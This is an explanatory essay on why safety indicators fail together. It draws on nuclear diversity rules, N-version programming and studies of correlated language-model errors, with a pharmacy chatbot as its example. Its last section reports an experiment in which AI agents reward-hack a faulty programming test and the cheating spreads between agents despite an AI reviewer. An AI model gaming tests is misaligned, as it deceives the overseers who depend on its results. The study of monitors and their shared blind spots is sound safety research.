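In the first row, the second leg adds nothing. The pharmacy would be in this row if it added a count of dosing complaints to its overall complaint rate, since both depend on customers noticing and reporting a bad answer. Having a pharmacist check a random sample of answers relies on different assumptions, such as the sample being representative, so it belongs further down the table.

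Confidence can't exceed 90% here because Bloomfield and Littlewood give no extra credit when both legs are sound. If they instead treat the claim as certain in that case, confidence with independent assumptions rises to 97.2%, though they call this perhaps unrealistically optimistic. They also doubt that the assumptions would be independent. Engineers who discover that their tests did not represent real use have learned that they misunderstand the system, so they should also trust their formal specification less.

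Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, model this kind of dependence. One leg proves that a program matches its specification. The other tests the program, using an oracle, a procedure that decides whether each result is right. Doubt about the specification also raises doubt about the oracle, so it affects both legs. In one reasonably plausible example, adding the second leg cuts the doubt to a third. In others, adding a second leg that fully supports the claim leaves less confidence than the first leg alone.

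The silent metric led to a similar apparent paradox. Its silence about 49 other assumptions was evidence that each of them held, but it also suggested that the metric was dead, which weakened the case for the filter. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts' judgements would produce such reversals.

### Bounds when nobody knows the dependence

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, recommend multiplying the doubts from independent legs of an argument, a rule they call the product of doubts. If testing gives 95% confidence in a claim and static analysis (examining the program without running it) gives 90%, the doubts are 5% and 10%. Their product is 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%.

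They then reduce this figure for doubt about the independence itself. If engineers are only 90% confident that the two legs are diverse and independent, the result is 0.9 × 99.5%, or about 89.5%. This seems too harsh, since testing gave 95% by itself. The calculation counts the case where the legs are dependent as zero, but the engineers would still have the better of the two legs. Counting that case at 95% gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

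Someone who knows nothing about the dependence can use the Fréchet bounds, which hold for any two events. If the events have probabilities *a* and *b*:

- The chance that both happen lies between the larger of 0 and *a* + *b* − 1, and the smaller of *a* and *b*.
- The chance that at least one happens lies between the larger of *a* and *b*, and the smaller of 1 and *a* + *b*.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider two legs that each provide 49% confidence. If the legs are independent, the combined doubt is 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.26, so the combined confidence is 74%. Without independence, it could be anywhere from 49%, if the second leg removes only concerns the first already removed, to 98%, if the legs remove entirely different concerns.

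If two indicators are each dead with probability 0.1, the bounds put the chance that both are dead between 0 and 0.1. Independence gives 0.01 and the beta-factor model gives 0.026, while a shared metric gives the maximum of 0.1. That maximum is the same for three, five or fifty metrics, so citing one metric for many assumptions gives the highest possible chance of missing every violation.

How the parts of an argument fit together can matter more than the confidence in each part. Bloomfield and Rushby combine three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%. If the main claim needs all three, the combined confidence is 61.2% when they are independent and 55% when their dependence is unknown. If each subclaim independently removes doubts about the main claim, the combined confidence is 99.7%.

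Monitoring usually needs every part to work. The 2025 paper on confidence in frontier AI safety cases considered a claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The claim requires monitoring to detect new kinds of cyberattack within a day (48% confidence), staff to update the safety case within five days of detection (81%), and staff to take the system offline within a further day (56%). Since each step depends on the ones before it, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the three and get about 22%. Even if the last two steps were certain, confidence in the claim would be only 48%.

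### Whether anyone should trust such numbers

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, argue for putting numbers on doubt. Suppose an expert is 1 − *x* confident that a system fails on fewer than a fraction *y* of demands, and says nothing more precise. In the worst case consistent with this, the system fails at the rate *y* with probability 1 − *x* and always fails with probability *x*. The chance of failure on a random demand is then at most *x* + *y* − *xy*. For an expert who is 99% confident in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, that is 0.01 + 0.001 − 0.00001, or about 0.011. Most of that, 0.01, comes from the expert's 1% doubt.

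The same calculation applies to the pharmacy. If the complaint rate has a 10% chance of being dead and otherwise misses 1% of violations, the chance of missing a violation is 0.1 + 0.01 − 0.001 = 0.109. Even reducing the 1% to zero would only lower that chance to 0.1.

The same paper reports an experiment with 12 experts who judged a safety function from a published case study. Three doubted it so much that they gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it failed on fewer than 1 in 100 demands, yet the average failure rate their judgements implied was about 1 in 100. Stating the judgements as numbers made that tension visible, but the experiment also shows how much experts can disagree after seeing the same material.

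NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) argued against such numbers in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They examined 12 techniques and tried to construct a case in which each gave an implausible answer. They succeeded with nine. Two of the other three had no worked example to start from, and the third's example was unsuitable.

One of their counterexamples closely resembles masking in the complaint total. An argument covers 21 hazards, with strong evidence for the claims about each, and the technique scores the support for overall safety at 0.80. When the researchers replaced the evidence on one hazard with strong contrary evidence, the score fell only to 0.77, and the technique still accepted the argument. They then merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system, and the score dropped to 0.08.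 In another technique, lowering confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced confidence in safety only from 90% to 86%.

Graydon and Holloway also point out that nobody has trustworthy data on how strongly a given kind of evidence supports a given kind of claim, so the inputs are expert guesses. People can then trust a precise-looking result more than a verbal judgement based on the same guesses. Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should rely on these techniques to decide which critical systems to deploy unless there is strong direct evidence that the results are trustworthy.

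Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids the counterexamples because engineers apply it only after they have judged an argument logically sound. An argument with strong evidence against one hazard would fail that earlier check, and engineers would have to repair it before calculating anything. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example of splitting hazards contrived, because each smaller piece of evidence would earn less confidence. They also multiply by confidence that the hazard list is complete, so a drop in that confidence from 99.9% to 85% lowers the result from 89.9% to 76.5%.

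The reply deals with most of the counterexamples, but it relies on engineers noticing the weak claim first, and with common-cause blindness they may not. A low complaint rate gives them no reason to doubt the filter assumption, so the argument would pass the logical check and go on to the arithmetic with high confidence.

The reply doesn't solve the shortage of data either. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the probabilities in one of their examples were "plucked from the air", and that the relationships among the numbers matter more than the values. They want assessors to use the method for "what if" exercises and for comparing arguments, as a supplement to logical review. They also acknowledge that surveyed practitioners have shown little enthusiasm for quantitative methods.

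The figures for shared metrics in this section are guesses too. In the first calculation, with three violations and perfect live metrics, the shared metric was 100 times as likely as separate metrics to miss all three. That assumed each metric is dead with probability 0.1. If the probability is 0.3, the chance of missing all three is 0.3 with a shared metric and 0.027 with separate ones, a ratio of 11. If it is 0.01, the chances are 0.01 and 0.000001, a ratio of 10,000. Sharing is worse at every probability between 0 and 1 as long as the separate metrics die independently, but the ratio can vary nearly a thousandfold depending on a probability that the pharmacy has never measured.

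## Diversity and independence rules from defence in depth

The pharmacy can't calculate how much its shared metric adds to the risk, because it has never measured how often the complaint rate stops working. Nuclear regulators have a similar problem with software. A reactor's protection system usually has several redundant channels, and if they all run the same program, they share its mistakes. A mistake that escapes testing can stay hidden until an unusual event triggers it. According to the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides the agency's reviewers, traditional design analysis can't predict how likely such a failure is. The NRC therefore has plant owners assume that the shared failure has happened and examine what would still protect the plant.

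### Independence between levels of defence

The IAEA's *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, last revised in 2016, sets design requirements for reactors around five levels of defence. The first level is meant to prevent departures from normal operation. The next three detect and correct departures, control accidents with safety systems, and limit the damage from a severe accident. The fifth is emergency response. The levels must be "independent as far as is practicable", so that the failure of one does not weaken the others.

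An operator may not justify running a plant without one level of defence by pointing to the levels that remain. The pharmacy's equivalent would be to leave a broken filter in service because customers can still ask a pharmacist. The pharmacy probably wouldn't do this knowingly, but it could fail to notice the broken filter when it uses one complaint rate to monitor both safeguards.

Some of the IAEA's detailed requirements, though written for power plant equipment, closely fit a shared metric. Under one of them, the failure of a support service, meaning a system that keeps safety equipment working, must not disable redundant parts of a safety system at the same time or compromise a system that fulfils diverse safety functions. The pharmacy's complaint log is a support service in this sense, because the monitoring of all five assumptions stops if the log stops recording.

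Equipment that performs several functions must also meet the standard for the most important one. Under that rule, the complaint rate would have to be good enough to detect dangerous doses, but the pharmacy set it up to detect unhappy customers. Designers should also prefer equipment that fails predictably and visibly. Failures in the complaint rate are hard to see because lost complaints make it look better.

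### Assuming that everything shared fails at once

The NRC's method for analysing shared failures comes from Preckshot, in *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, which the agency published in 1994 as NUREG/CR-6303. An analyst takes these steps:

1. Divide the system into blocks. A block is the smallest part whose internal failure should not spread to other equipment, such as one computer.
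2. Decide which blocks are so similar that one cause could defeat them all.
3. Assume that all the similar blocks fail together, and that their outputs are as harmful as they could credibly be.
4. For each accident in the plant's safety analysis, work out whether the remaining equipment would keep the plant within its limits.

The analyst does not need to know why a block fails. Listing every possible software error would be impossible, and many errors have the same effect on the output.

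The pharmacy can apply the same steps, using its five assumptions in place of the list of accidents. Its blocks might be the complaint log, the counter that tallies conversations, and the dashboard. In all 15 combinations of a violated assumption and a failed block, the pharmacy has no other indicator to reveal the violation.

Preckshot distinguishes three types of failure, and each has a counterpart in field metrics. One type stays undetected until an accident occurs and the protection system doesn't respond. Similarly, a complaint log that has stopped recording harms nobody until a safety assumption fails.

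An accident can distort the readings of the sensors that should detect it. The pharmacy's complaint rate is distorted in a similar way when it falls because customers have stopped asking pharmacists. Preckshot recommends measuring something else as well, since nobody can predict every way an accident might affect a sensor.

The remaining type begins with a sensor shared by the reactor's ordinary control system and its emergency shutdown system. If the sensor fails, the control system may put the reactor in danger while the shutdown system fails to detect the problem. A company creates the same arrangement when it uses one metric both to adjust its product and to check it, as OpenAI did with user approval for its GPT-4o update.

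### Six kinds of diversity, applied to indicators

Preckshot lists six kinds of diversity and ranks the ways of achieving each by how much they help. He also warns that diversity is no substitute for independence. Analysts assume that diverse parts fail together if one depends on another. For example, the pharmacy might count complaints and also have a pharmacist check answers, but only the answers that customers had complained about. The pharmacist's check would add diversity, but it would stop if customers stopped complaining.

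**Signal diversity** means measuring different quantities, so that one can reveal a problem even if the sensors misread another. The strongest form measures different quantities, such as pressure and neutron flow, through different physical effects. Measuring different quantities through the same physical effect is weaker, and adding sensors of the same kind for the same quantity is weakest. For the pharmacy's filter, a separate count of dosing complaints is close to the weakest option because it counts some of the same complaints again. Thumbs-down ratings on dosing answers are a different quantity, but they also depend on customers noticing errors. A pharmacist who compares answers with the leaflets checks the answers directly, without relying on customers to notice errors.

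**Functional diversity** means using systems that do different jobs but have overlapping safety effects. A reactor can stop its chain reaction by inserting control rods or by adding boron, which absorbs neutrons. The pharmacy's dispensing staff already check orders for unusual quantities. If the assistant starts recommending double doses, some customers will order more tablets and the staff will stop more orders. A count of stopped orders would give some evidence of how well the filter works, although the staff check orders for another reason. It would miss customers who take a double dose from a packet they already have.

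**Design diversity** means solving the same problem in different ways. Using analogue equipment alongside digital equipment ranks highest, and rearranging the same components ranks lowest. Waiting for complaints and actively looking for faults are different ways of monitoring, so the pharmacy could have testers put risky dosing questions to the live assistant every week. A second complaint form would only rearrange the first approach.

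**Equipment diversity** is greatest when different manufacturers supply fundamentally different designs. Different brand names are weak evidence of this, because two suppliers may sell the same circuit board under different labels. AI products can realistically have the same problem. If the pharmacy uses a language model to grade the assistant's answers, the grader should not run on the same underlying model as the assistant, but a grading service sold under another brand name might do so.

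**Software diversity** comes from separately written programs that serve the same purpose. Different algorithms and logic help most, and different programming languages help least. Two programs can also fail together if they share an operating system. Preckshot mentioned sparse evidence that programmers working from the same requirements make similar mistakes too often. If the pharmacy rewrote its dashboard in another language but copied the rule for what counts as a complaint, the new version would repeat any mistake in that rule.

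For **human diversity**, Preckshot ranks different companies first, then different management teams within one company, then different engineers, and finally different testers. Management ranks above engineers because managers control resources and culture, so a pharmacist who reports to the manager with the complaint bonus is a weaker check than one who reports to someone else. An outside company with little experience may bring fundamental errors as well as a fresh view. Preckshot considers human diversity the hardest of the six types to assess.

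The table compares four possible second indicators for the assumption that the filter works. The judgements are illustrative.

| Second indicator | Measures something other than complaints | Uses different people | Still shares with the complaint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of dosing complaints | No | No | Customers, complaint log and support staff |
| Thumbs-down ratings on dosing answers | Yes | No | Customers' ability to notice a bad answer |
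| Pharmacist's check of 500 random answers | Yes | Yes, if the pharmacist is outside the product team | Conversation records |
| Outside testers' questions to the live assistant | Yes | Yes | Whoever responds to an alarm |

The testers share least with the complaint rate, but they have to guess what customers ask, while the pharmacist's sample comes from real conversations. If teenagers start using a slang term for a medicine, their conversations may appear in the sample long before any tester thinks of the term.

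### How much diversity is enough

Plant owners had trouble applying the 1994 method. Their analyses typically concluded that human diversity was the only kind they could apply without much uncertainty about whether the regulator would accept it. In response, the NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2010), also known as NUREG/CR-7007, addressed the question "how much diversity is enough?" The researchers studied practice in aviation, aerospace, railways and the chemical industry, and at nuclear plants outside the United States. They grouped acceptable combinations into three strategies:

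- **Strategy A** combines fundamentally different technologies, such as analogue and digital equipment.
- **Strategy B** combines distinct approaches within one technology, such as an ordinary microprocessor and a chip whose logic circuits engineers configure for the task.
- **Strategy C** combines variations within one approach, such as two microprocessors with different architectures.

The researchers also developed a method for scoring the diversity of a system. Fourteen years later, the NRC told its reviewers that nobody had benchmarked the method and that a score should not be the sole basis for accepting a design. According to an IAEA report on diverse backup systems, design criteria vary among countries and there is no consensus on an adequate level of diversity. Nuclear engineers have worked on this question for decades without agreeing on a number, so the pharmacy should be wary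 of any claim that two or three indicators per assumption are enough.

The NRC's position has also become more flexible. In 1993 it required a diverse backup wherever an assumed shared failure could disable a safety function. Under the policy it approved in 2023, an applicant can instead show that other measures adequately prevent or mitigate the failure, or that the failure would add little risk. The depth of the analysis should match the risk.

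When applicants rely on diversity within a digital system, each diverse part must be able to perform the safety function by itself. The parts must not share power supplies, memory or communication modules whose failure could cause unacceptable harm, or maintenance tools whose failure could affect them all. The operator must also check periodically that each part still works. Two indicators that use one complaint log would fail the condition on sharing, and the pharmacy has never run a periodic check of its complaint rate.

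Testing can replace diversity only in very simple systems, because the tests must cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the logic. No one can do this for an assistant that accepts free text, so pharmacies and other operators of such assistants have to use diversity or other measures.

### Scoring and analysing dependence in industry and cars

The checklist in Part 6 of IEC 61508 assigns points for defences against shared failures, and the total determines the beta factor. It includes questions about physical separation, diversity, whether different people maintain the channels at different times, and whether designers understand common-cause failures. For sensors, a score of 120 or more gives a beta factor of 1%, and a score below 45 gives 10%.

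The standard scores each measure in two columns, and frequent automatic diagnostic tests increase the value of one column because a shared cause may not disable both channels at once. If damp slowly corrodes two sensors, a test may find the first fault before the second sensor fails. Similarly, if a redesign of the pharmacy's site gradually reduces complaints and ratings, a weekly comparison of the two might show one falling first. By the time of a monthly comparison, both would be more likely to be low already.

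The pharmacy could borrow the checklist's questions but not its scores, which apply to industrial hardware.

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, requires manufacturers to analyse dependent failures without expressing the result as a beta factor. Dependent failures include common-cause failures and cascading failures, in which one part's failure causes another's. Two parts count as independent only if neither kind could lead to a violation of a safety requirement. Engineers look for coupling factors, such as shared resources, shared information inputs, identical components and communication between the parts.

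Manufacturers may split a demanding safety requirement between two redundant parts and build each to a less demanding standard if the parts are sufficiently independent. The same condition makes sense for indicators, because two mediocre indicators can replace one good one if they fail for different reasons.

### Where the analogy weakens

Reactor protection systems must sometimes act within seconds, while the pharmacy calculates its complaint rate once a month. The IAEA requires automatic action wherever a fault needs a prompt and reliable response. Designers can rely on people only if they have procedures to follow and enough time between detecting the problem and having to act. Preckshot calls monitoring by human operators the slowest but most flexible layer of a reactor's defences, since people can react to events nobody planned for.

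Suppose the filter fails on the first day of a month and starts letting through 200 dangerous answers a month, or about 7 a day. Customers will have received about 200 before anyone calculates the rate, and nearly 50 more if finding and repairing the fault takes another week. A better indicator would shorten this delay, but no monthly number can prevent the first 200. For harm that accumulates this quickly, the pharmacy needs an automatic safeguard, such as a program that blocks any answer with a dose above the leaflet's maximum. Diversity among indicators is more useful for assumptions that fail gradually, such as the one about customers asking pharmacists.

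Monitoring people's use of a product also provides fewer independent signals than monitoring a reactor. A pressure gauge and a neutron detector respond to physical effects, whether or not anybody notices them. Most indicators for a chat assistant draw on the same users or the same conversation records. A privacy rule that deletes conversations after a week could weaken a pharmacist's sample, an automatic grader and a count of risky questions at once. The pharmacy can get some information from other sources, such as its dispensing staff, outside testers and phone calls to customers, but it can't meet the NRC's condition on shared resources as fully as a power plant can. The IAEA's wording, "as far as is practicable", is a more realistic standard.

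Reactor engineers can also simulate an accident to see which backup signal would cross its limit if the main one failed, whereas the pharmacy can only estimate how many customers would notice a wrong dose. The pharmacy can show that two indicators share a log, but it can't show with the same confidence that either would respond.

Alarms also depend on a common response. In *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, Gregoire makes this point about the barriers that protect nuclear sites from intruders. The layers are not independent, because each only detects or delays an intruder, and somebody still has to respond. If the pharmacy sent the alarms from five excellent indicators to one engineer, her absence would be a common cause of failure for all five.

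The analogy is strongest for the effect of sharing. All four layers in Preckshot's analysis rely on sensors, and he treats preventing one sensor failure from disabling more than one layer as a serious safety concern. The pharmacy's filter can still block answers if the complaint-rate metric fails, but the pharmacy loses the chance to discover that the filter and its backup have both stopped working.

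### What rules for indicators and AI systems require

UL 4600's rule against relying on lagging indicators alone encourages diverse signals but does not guarantee that they are independent. The pharmacy could add a leading indicator, such as the share of users who click "this answer was unclear", and still depend on the same customers noticing the same problems.

As Ratiu and colleagues report, the standard also highly recommends comparing the predictions of leading metrics with what lagging metrics later show, and recalibrating the leading ones. This check works only if the two sets of numbers can differ. If a broken log lowers both, they will still match and the comparison will be falsely reassuring. Manufacturers must also consider whether a software update requires new indicators, which is useful when an update changes how customers report problems.

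Ratiu and colleagues list eleven challenges to the argument that a set of indicators keeps a safety case valid. They include gaps in coverage, late warnings and ineffective responses, but none concerns a single fault that disables several indicators at once. For brevity, the researchers challenged only the claims they considered more uncertain, and did not challenge one about dependable data collection. The faulty record that kept waiting-list entries out of the VA's central database suggests that this claim should be challenged too.

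The main European document for AI is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers developers of the most capable models, so it might apply to the pharmacy's supplier but not to the pharmacy. The code's suggested monitoring methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who report flaws, and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. The first three all depend on somebody noticing and reporting a problem, so a developer that chose only those would have three methods with the same weakness.

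METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might put the code into practice. METR based it mainly on the code, but stresses that it may not fully comply and is not a recommendation. Under the draft, a developer monitors its models' abilities, tendencies and effects after release. It also gives independent outside evaluators access to the models' most capable versions, including their reasoning and versions with minimal safeguards, unless a model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one.

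In METR's summary of these duties, "independent" describes the evaluators, and the summary lists no requirement that a developer's monitoring methods be independent of one another. Outside evaluators provide the kind of human diversity that Preckshot ranks highest, and access to a model without most of its safeguards helps them learn what the model could do. That access is much less useful for discovering that a released product's users have changed or that their complaints are getting lost.

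The draft also has a developer repeat its full risk assessment when its underlying assumptions change, and at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. The fixed schedule matters more for common-cause blindness, because it prompts a new assessment even if every field metric has failed. But the developer can skip the six-monthly assessment if the model's abilities, tendencies and conditions of use have not changed since its last report to the EU's AI Office. To know that nothing has changed, it may have to rely on the same monitoring that the assessment could have shown to be broken.

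## Why different indicators can still fail together

The diversity rules are based on the hope that things built differently will fail independently. Software engineers tested this in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program without talking to each other, a computer runs all the versions at once, and the majority answer is used. If each version gets one input in 1,000 wrong and the versions fail independently, a given pair will both fail on only one input in a million. Anyone who adds a second indicator to an assumption and multiplies the two failure probabilities is also relying on independence.

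### Twenty-seven programs for one task

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. For each input, it checked 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and returned 241 yes-or-no results. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. All 27 then ran on the same million inputs, and a program failed on an input if any of its results differed from those of a thoroughly checked reference program.

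Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst got fewer than 1% of inputs wrong. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. In the experiment, this happened on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed together.

Recruiting programmers at two universities did not prevent shared failures. One program from Virginia failed on 71 inputs, and two programs from California failed on all of the same 71, so a vote among those three would have been wrong each time. Some shared faults had recognisable causes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as 0. Knight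 and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, since the specification was clear on both points.

Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment as a casual classroom exercise with too little testing and a task too small to leave much room for diversity. They also cited their own experiments, in which identical faults were rare.

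In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, far below any failure rate the critics had published for their own programs. The critics' specifications were longer because they dictated algorithms and data structures, which leaves programmers less room to differ. One of the critics later worked on a NASA study of 20 programs that also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

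The critics had counted identical faults, but according to the reply, a vote goes wrong whenever most of the programs fail on the same input, even if their faults look unrelated. Two indicators can also fail together through different faults. For example, if a model update makes the wording of answers more confident, customers doubt fewer of them, and an automatic grader that favors that style could also give them higher marks.

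Some criticism of Knight and Leveson's experiment still holds. The programmers were students working on one small problem, and Knight and Leveson themselves limited their conclusion to that problem. The experiment did not show that diversity is useless, although people often cite it that way. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that votes among three of the 27 programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some trios did worse than some single programs. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, paired each Virginia program with each California program and counted only the inputs on which both failed. On average, the pairs failed 64 times less often than single programs, but 30 times more often than they would if failures were independent.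 Neither ratio can be assumed to hold for other projects.

### Why separate teams stumble on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain the pattern without assuming that anyone copied anyone. Some inputs are harder than others, and they are hard for everybody. Let θ(*x*) be the share of all the programmers who might have done the job whose program would fail on input *x*. If two programmers are picked at random, the chance that both fail on *x* is θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

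P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the probability of joint failure if the programs failed independently. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard, so even programs written in complete isolation will normally fail together more often than that.

Suppose the pharmacy receives 100 complaints about wrong doses, and software has to file them under "dosing". Ninety are plain ("it told me to take four, the box says two"), and 5% of the classifiers that companies might build would misfile each one. Ten are vague ("felt awful since I started the new tablets"), and 55% of classifiers would misfile each of those. The average classifier then misses 4.5 plain complaints and 5.5 vague ones, or 10% of the total. If their misses were independent, two classifiers picked at random would both miss 1% of complaints, but they actually both miss 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1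 × 0.55², which is 3.25%. Once the first classifier has missed a complaint, the chance that the second misses it too is about a third.

Adding classifiers helps less when they tend to fail on the same complaints. A majority vote of three would miss 6.4% of the complaints, compared with 2.8% if their errors were independent. With a very large number of classifiers, the vote gets every plain complaint right and every vague one wrong, so it misses 10%, the same as one classifier. Eckhardt and Lee also found in their model that adding more can make the vote worse, which happens when some inputs defeat more than half of the developers. The pharmacy could instead file a complaint under "dosing" if any one classifier says so, which avoids the problem but produces more false alarms.

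In one of the paper's examples, a program fails on average on 2 inputs in 10,000, and the designers want a voting system that fails less than once in a billion. If the versions failed independently, five would be enough, but the paper's model requires 17. That model uses an assumed distribution of difficulty, because nobody had measured the real one.

### Methods that find different things hard

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that come from different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, so the formula becomes

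P(both fail) = (average of θ for A) × (average of θ for B) + covariance of the two.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B, the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

The pharmacy could try this by adding software that ignores the customer's wording. It finds the conversation behind each complaint and compares the dose in the assistant's answer with the leaflet. Suppose that customers with vague complaints mostly type them into the chat, where the conversation is easy to find, while many of those with plain complaints send an email that the software can't link to anything. The numbers are invented:

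| Share missed | 90 plain complaints | 10 vague complaints | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier that reads the complaint | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Software that checks the conversation | 11% | 1% | 10% |
| Two classifiers that read the complaint, both miss | 0.25% | 30.25% | 3.25% |
| One classifier and the conversation check, both miss | 0.55% | 0.55% | 0.55% |

All three devices are equally good alone, but replacing the second classifier with the conversation check cuts joint misses by a factor of six, to about half of what we would expect if the misses were independent.

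But this requires knowing in advance which inputs each method finds hard. Popov and colleagues say that developers can't tell beforehand whether they have reached independence, let alone beaten it, and should expect to do worse than independence. They still favour requiring different designs and methods over only keeping the developers apart, because forced diversity performs better in the worst case. One way to force diversity is the signal diversity described earlier. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of aircraft that estimate altitude with instruments based on different physical principles.

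Keeping people apart can also make errors harder to catch. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because separate teams would have had to restrict communication between software and system engineers, and that communication catches errors in the requirements. Similarly, a pharmacist who checks answers but never hears about product changes could miss errors.

### Language models as classifiers and reviewers

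A pharmacy would probably use language models to sort complaints and to check a sample of conversations for wrong answers. It might buy the two services from different companies and call them independent.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% if wrong answers were chosen at random. Across 71 models and a second set of 14,042 questions, it was 60%, compared with 33%. Twenty models that rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions also made correlated errors.

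A pair of classifiers fails worst when both give the same wrong answer. A pharmacy that sorts complaints with two models can ask a person to look at any complaint the models label differently, but if both label a dosing complaint "delivery", nobody has a reason to check it.

Choosing models from different companies made little difference. With accuracy held constant, two models from the same company agreed on errors about 7 percentage points more often than pairs from different companies in the first set, and 2 points more often in the second. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even across companies.

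This measure doesn't show how often two models are both wrong in the first place. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy. If two models are each right 90% of the time and err independently, they will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. The basic score is the observed percentage minus 82, divided by the largest possible difference, 18 points. If the observed percentage is 91%, the score is 0.5, and both models are wrong on 5.5% of questions instead of the 1% expected from independent errors. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option.

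Researchers compared 130 models in five accuracy bands, matching each model only with models from other developers, and found that the similarity of their mistakes rose with accuracy. They also had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others without a reference solution. Judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own (the average correlation was 0.84), and the effect remained after the researchers controlled for the models' actual accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

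Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier and relied mostly on multiple-choice questions, which is a different task from reading complaints. Two models can also share a larger fraction of their errors and still be wrong together less often. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and its partner shares 55% of those errors, both are wrong on 5.5% of questions. In a better pair, with a 4% error rate and 70% overlap, both are wrong on 2.8%. The better pair is safer, but its second model adds less.

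In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested whether different programs fail together. They gave Knight and Leveson's specification to five AI coding systems running 23 models, in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, while 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

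The researchers took the pairs in which both programs failed at least once and counted how many failed on exactly the same inputs. This happened in 34 of 52 pairs (65%) when one coding system had written both programs, and in 87 of 158 (55%) when different systems had. The most common shared mistake was computing the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

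Voting in threes still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which the researchers call strong evidence that the method is useful. The average overstates the benefit a little, because one bad program caused more than half of all the individual failures, and any two good partners outvote it. Many trios failed on 419 inputs, the most for any trio, because two of their members had the same fault. Voting removed isolated mistakes but not shared ones. The experiment covers one specification, with one attempt per combination of system, model and language.

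The pharmacy's reviewer may share the assistant's mistakes as well as the classifier's. If a manufacturer changes the maximum dose and both models learned the old one, the assistant will give the old dose and the reviewer will mark it correct, even if the models come from different companies. A reviewer given the current leaflet works from different information, which removes the most obvious reason for the two to make the same mistake. Goel and colleagues did not test that arrangement.

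### Violations that spread between agents

In the cases so far, failures coincide because the systems resemble each other. AI agents that read one another's work can also pass a violation on. This further undermines the earlier calculations, which depend on safety assumptions failing independently.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

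Vaid's largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Every agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were honest. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was 12% after three rounds.

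The 44% and 2% don't cleanly measure influence, because only the first cheater was placed deliberately, and agents near later cheaters may have had problems that invited cheating. Smaller experiments that changed only what agents saw are stronger evidence. In one, cheating spread even though the AI reviewer serving as an indicator rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the agents who then saw a cheat in the shared record, 34% still cheated.

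The result may not generalize. All the networks ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5, which Vaid tested outside the networks, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

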